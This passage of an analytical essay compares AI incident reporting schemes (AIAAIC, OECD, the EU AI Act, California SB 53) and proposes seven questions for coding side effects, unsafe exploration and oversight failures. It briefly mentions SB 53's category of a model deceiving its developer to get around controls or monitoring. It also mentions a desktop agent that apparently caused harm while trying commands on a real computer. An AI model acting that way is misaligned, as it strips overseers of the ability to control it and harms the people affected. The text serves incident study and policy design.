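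Logs also expire, so the evidence may be gone if an incident becomes public six months after it happens. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers opt for no storage. The paper proposes keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an investigation begins or the agent does risky work. This would reduce privacy, because the logs contain whatever users typed.

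### Two schemes outside the AIID

The AIAAIC Repository is a public collection of incidents and controversies. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, gave it a code set with nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. Coders can assign as many harms as they find and mark each as actual or potential.

The code set deliberately leaves out causes, so none of the three problems has a code. Abercrombie and colleagues wanted categories that the general public could understand and that did not depend on any particular technology. They suggest adding causes later, but warn that this would require more interpretation.

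The code "Over-reliance" has a misleading name. It refers to a psychological harm, an unfettered or obsessive belief in a system that leads to effects such as addiction, anxiety or complacency. A coder could apply it to a crash in which a driver had trusted the autopilot, but it would describe the driver's state of mind without recording that the driver was supposed to intervene and failed to.

*Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025), co-written by AIAAIC's founder, also argues against mixing the two kinds of category, and criticises a Microsoft taxonomy for listing "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. The paper is right that a missing fail-safe is not itself an injury. But it is very close to an oversight failure, so anyone who deletes it from a list of harms should add it to a list of causes so that the code set can still record it.

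The OECD does ask about causes. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 criteria for use across countries, seven of them mandatory. One of the seven is how the AI system relates to the incident. Reporters may choose several of six categories and add an explanation, and three of the categories cover oversight failures:

| Category | Oversight failure it covers | What else it covers |
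|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | A physician accepts a wrong treatment that the system suggested | Someone uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent |
| Human error | An operator doesn't monitor the system adequately | A developer trains a model on flawed data |
| Failure to act | A fraud detector doesn't flag suspicious payments | Any other system that misses what it should have handled |

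This is better than most of the AIID's code sets in two respects. It covers mechanisms as well as people, unlike the oversight category that Hoffmann derived from CSET's annotations, and it would let a reporter describe the Tempe crash as both a malfunction and a human error. But the first category combines people who trust a system too much with people who abuse it, so its total would be hard to interpret without reading the explanations.

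Side effects have no category. "Direct cause" requires a malfunction or an erroneous output, and there may be neither when a system breaks something while doing its job well. A reporter would have to choose "other" or explain the problem in the free text.

Exploration came closer to having a field. Perset and colleagues began with 88 criteria from four existing frameworks, including whether a model could keep evolving before or after deployment. That criterion would at least have identified systems that were still learning, but it is not among the final 29, which do include the terms of the system's licence. The drafters automatically kept a criterion if three of the four frameworks had it, and otherwise only if they thought it added essential information. This method tends to reproduce the existing frameworks' gaps in the new form.

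### Duties to report

Unlike the schemes above, which are voluntary, the European Union's AI Act of June 2024 requires some companies, including providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, to report "serious incidents". These are incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* summarises the reporting deadlines in Article 73 of the Act as two days for the disruption of infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases.

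*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models on what an incident report should contain. Signatories would describe "the chain of events" behind the incident, as far as they could reconstruct it, and provide a root-cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them. The final Code, not this draft, binds signatories.

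A report of this kind could describe any of the three problems, but only in free text. The draft's root-cause analysis also focuses on why the model produced its output. An employee who ignored an alarm did not help produce that output, so the employee belongs in the chain of events but might not appear in the analysis of causes.

The European Commission's reporting template is similarly open. It includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definitive causes for the final report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that the template's questions about impact focus narrowly on users. That focus is poorly suited to side effects, which often hurt people who never used the system, such as a pedestrian or the magazine editors overwhelmed by AI-written stories.

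The Act's definition covers harm that has occurred and omits near misses. Nobody has to report a case where an operator shuts down a system before it causes harm, so regulators will see oversight failures but not how often oversight works.

California's SB 53 goes further in one narrow area. Its "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York has adopted the same definition. This gives a legal name to oversight failures in which the system defeats its overseers, but not to the much more ordinary kind in which the overseers aren't paying attention.

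Regulators can demand logs that volunteer coders never see, so mandatory reports could greatly reduce the number of unknowns. The public may not benefit, however. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* expects confidential investigations to stay within a small group that may lack technical expertise, and it recommends that regulators publish part of the data or regular summaries of trends.

### Codes, free text, or both

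| Scheme | Side effects | Unsafe exploration | Oversight failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | Broader code (safety failure) | None | Partial codes (trust exploitation, controls) |
| AIAAIC | None | None | None |
| OECD | Free text | Free text | Scattered (three categories) |
| EU | Free text | Free text | Free text |

Form designers have to choose between the two kinds of answer. Closed codes can be counted immediately, but they depend on what the designers thought important at the time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* gives the example of a code set based on AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". Updating the codes solves that problem but makes new counts hard to compare with old ones.

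Free text keeps details that nobody thought to ask about. But somebody must recode it before counting anything, and a company asked for the likely cause may write only "software error".

AIR's curators both keep the original description of what triggered each event and use fixed rules to sort the descriptions into eight families. The families didn't cover enough of the triggers, since 113 of the 487 ended up under "other". But because the curators had kept the descriptions, they could add a ninth family and sort all the old records again.

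Designers also disagree about whether to code causes or harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes this as the key difference between existing code sets, but says it doesn't have to be settled. Legal definitions must agree because they determine who has to report, but one database can use several code sets because they are used to answer different questions.

This argument is convincing for databases, where a second team can always add its codes later, but less so for a form that a company must complete within days, because every mandatory question leaves less time for the others. The OECD made only seven of its 29 criteria mandatory for much the same reason. On such a form, a few precise questions about causes would be better than a vague one.

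The template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* partly does this. Reporters first describe what the system did or failed to do, without explaining it. They then give suspected causes in free text and tick any of nine boxes, such as "model issue", "user behaviour" and "unknown". The template counts affected non-users separately, which would help record side effects. But the boxes are broader than CSETv0's three causes. An operator's inattention could be recorded under user behaviour, organisational context or governance, and a reward function that left out bystanders would share the "model issue" box with many other faults.

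### Seven questions

The definitions of the three problems can be rewritten as questions answered yes, no or unknown. The table applies these questions to four incidents, with answers based on the public accounts.

| Question | Starbucks | Tempe | Tay | Desktop agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the system carrying out its task when it did the harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| 2. Did its objective or instructions leave out what it harmed? | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
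| 3. Was it still learning? | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Did it take the harmful action to find out what would happen? | No | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| 5. Was a person or mechanism supposed to monitor, correct or stop it? | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| 6. Did that person or mechanism do so before the harm? | No | No | No | No |
| 7. Did they have the means and enough time? | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

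An incident counts as a side effect if the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both "yes", and as unsafe exploration if the answers to questions 3 and 4 are both "yes". It counts as an oversight failure if the answer to question 5 is "yes" and the answer to question 6 is "no". If an answer is unknown and no other answer rules the problem out, the incident counts as a possible case of that problem.

These four incidents therefore include between one and four side effects, up to two cases of unsafe exploration, and between two and four oversight failures. The ranges are wide but bounded, and they show which missing facts would narrow them. The desktop agent incident may be a case of all three problems, and its logs could probably settle the first two.

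Question 7 separates an operator who looked away from one who had no working stop button, which matters for prevention and blame. The answer doesn't affect the count. For the Tempe crash, the answer is "yes" because police called it entirely avoidable, though that is open to dispute.

Some of the wording needs a rule, such as what counts as "learning" in question 3. The desktop agent counts because it could read each command's result before choosing the next, even though its underlying model didn't change. A stricter rule would count only systems in training. The broader rule seems better because agents that try commands on real computers can do the same kind of damage as robots that try movements.

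A coder might answer "no" to Question 5 if a company should have assigned a supervisor but didn't, and the count would then miss the worst failures of oversight. The instructions should therefore say that a requirement for supervision in a law, the company's own policy or the product's manual is enough for a "yes".

Coders will seldom be able to answer question 2 from press reports, but they will often be able to answer questions 5 and 6. A two-stage form could include questions 1, 5 and 6 in the first report and leave the others until the developer has examined the logs. Atherton and McGregor explain that the AIID records allegations without ruling on them, so a "yes" in a press database of this kind would mean only that a source supports that answer. Coders should link each answer to the passage they relied on, so that later readers can check it or use the passage to answer new questions.
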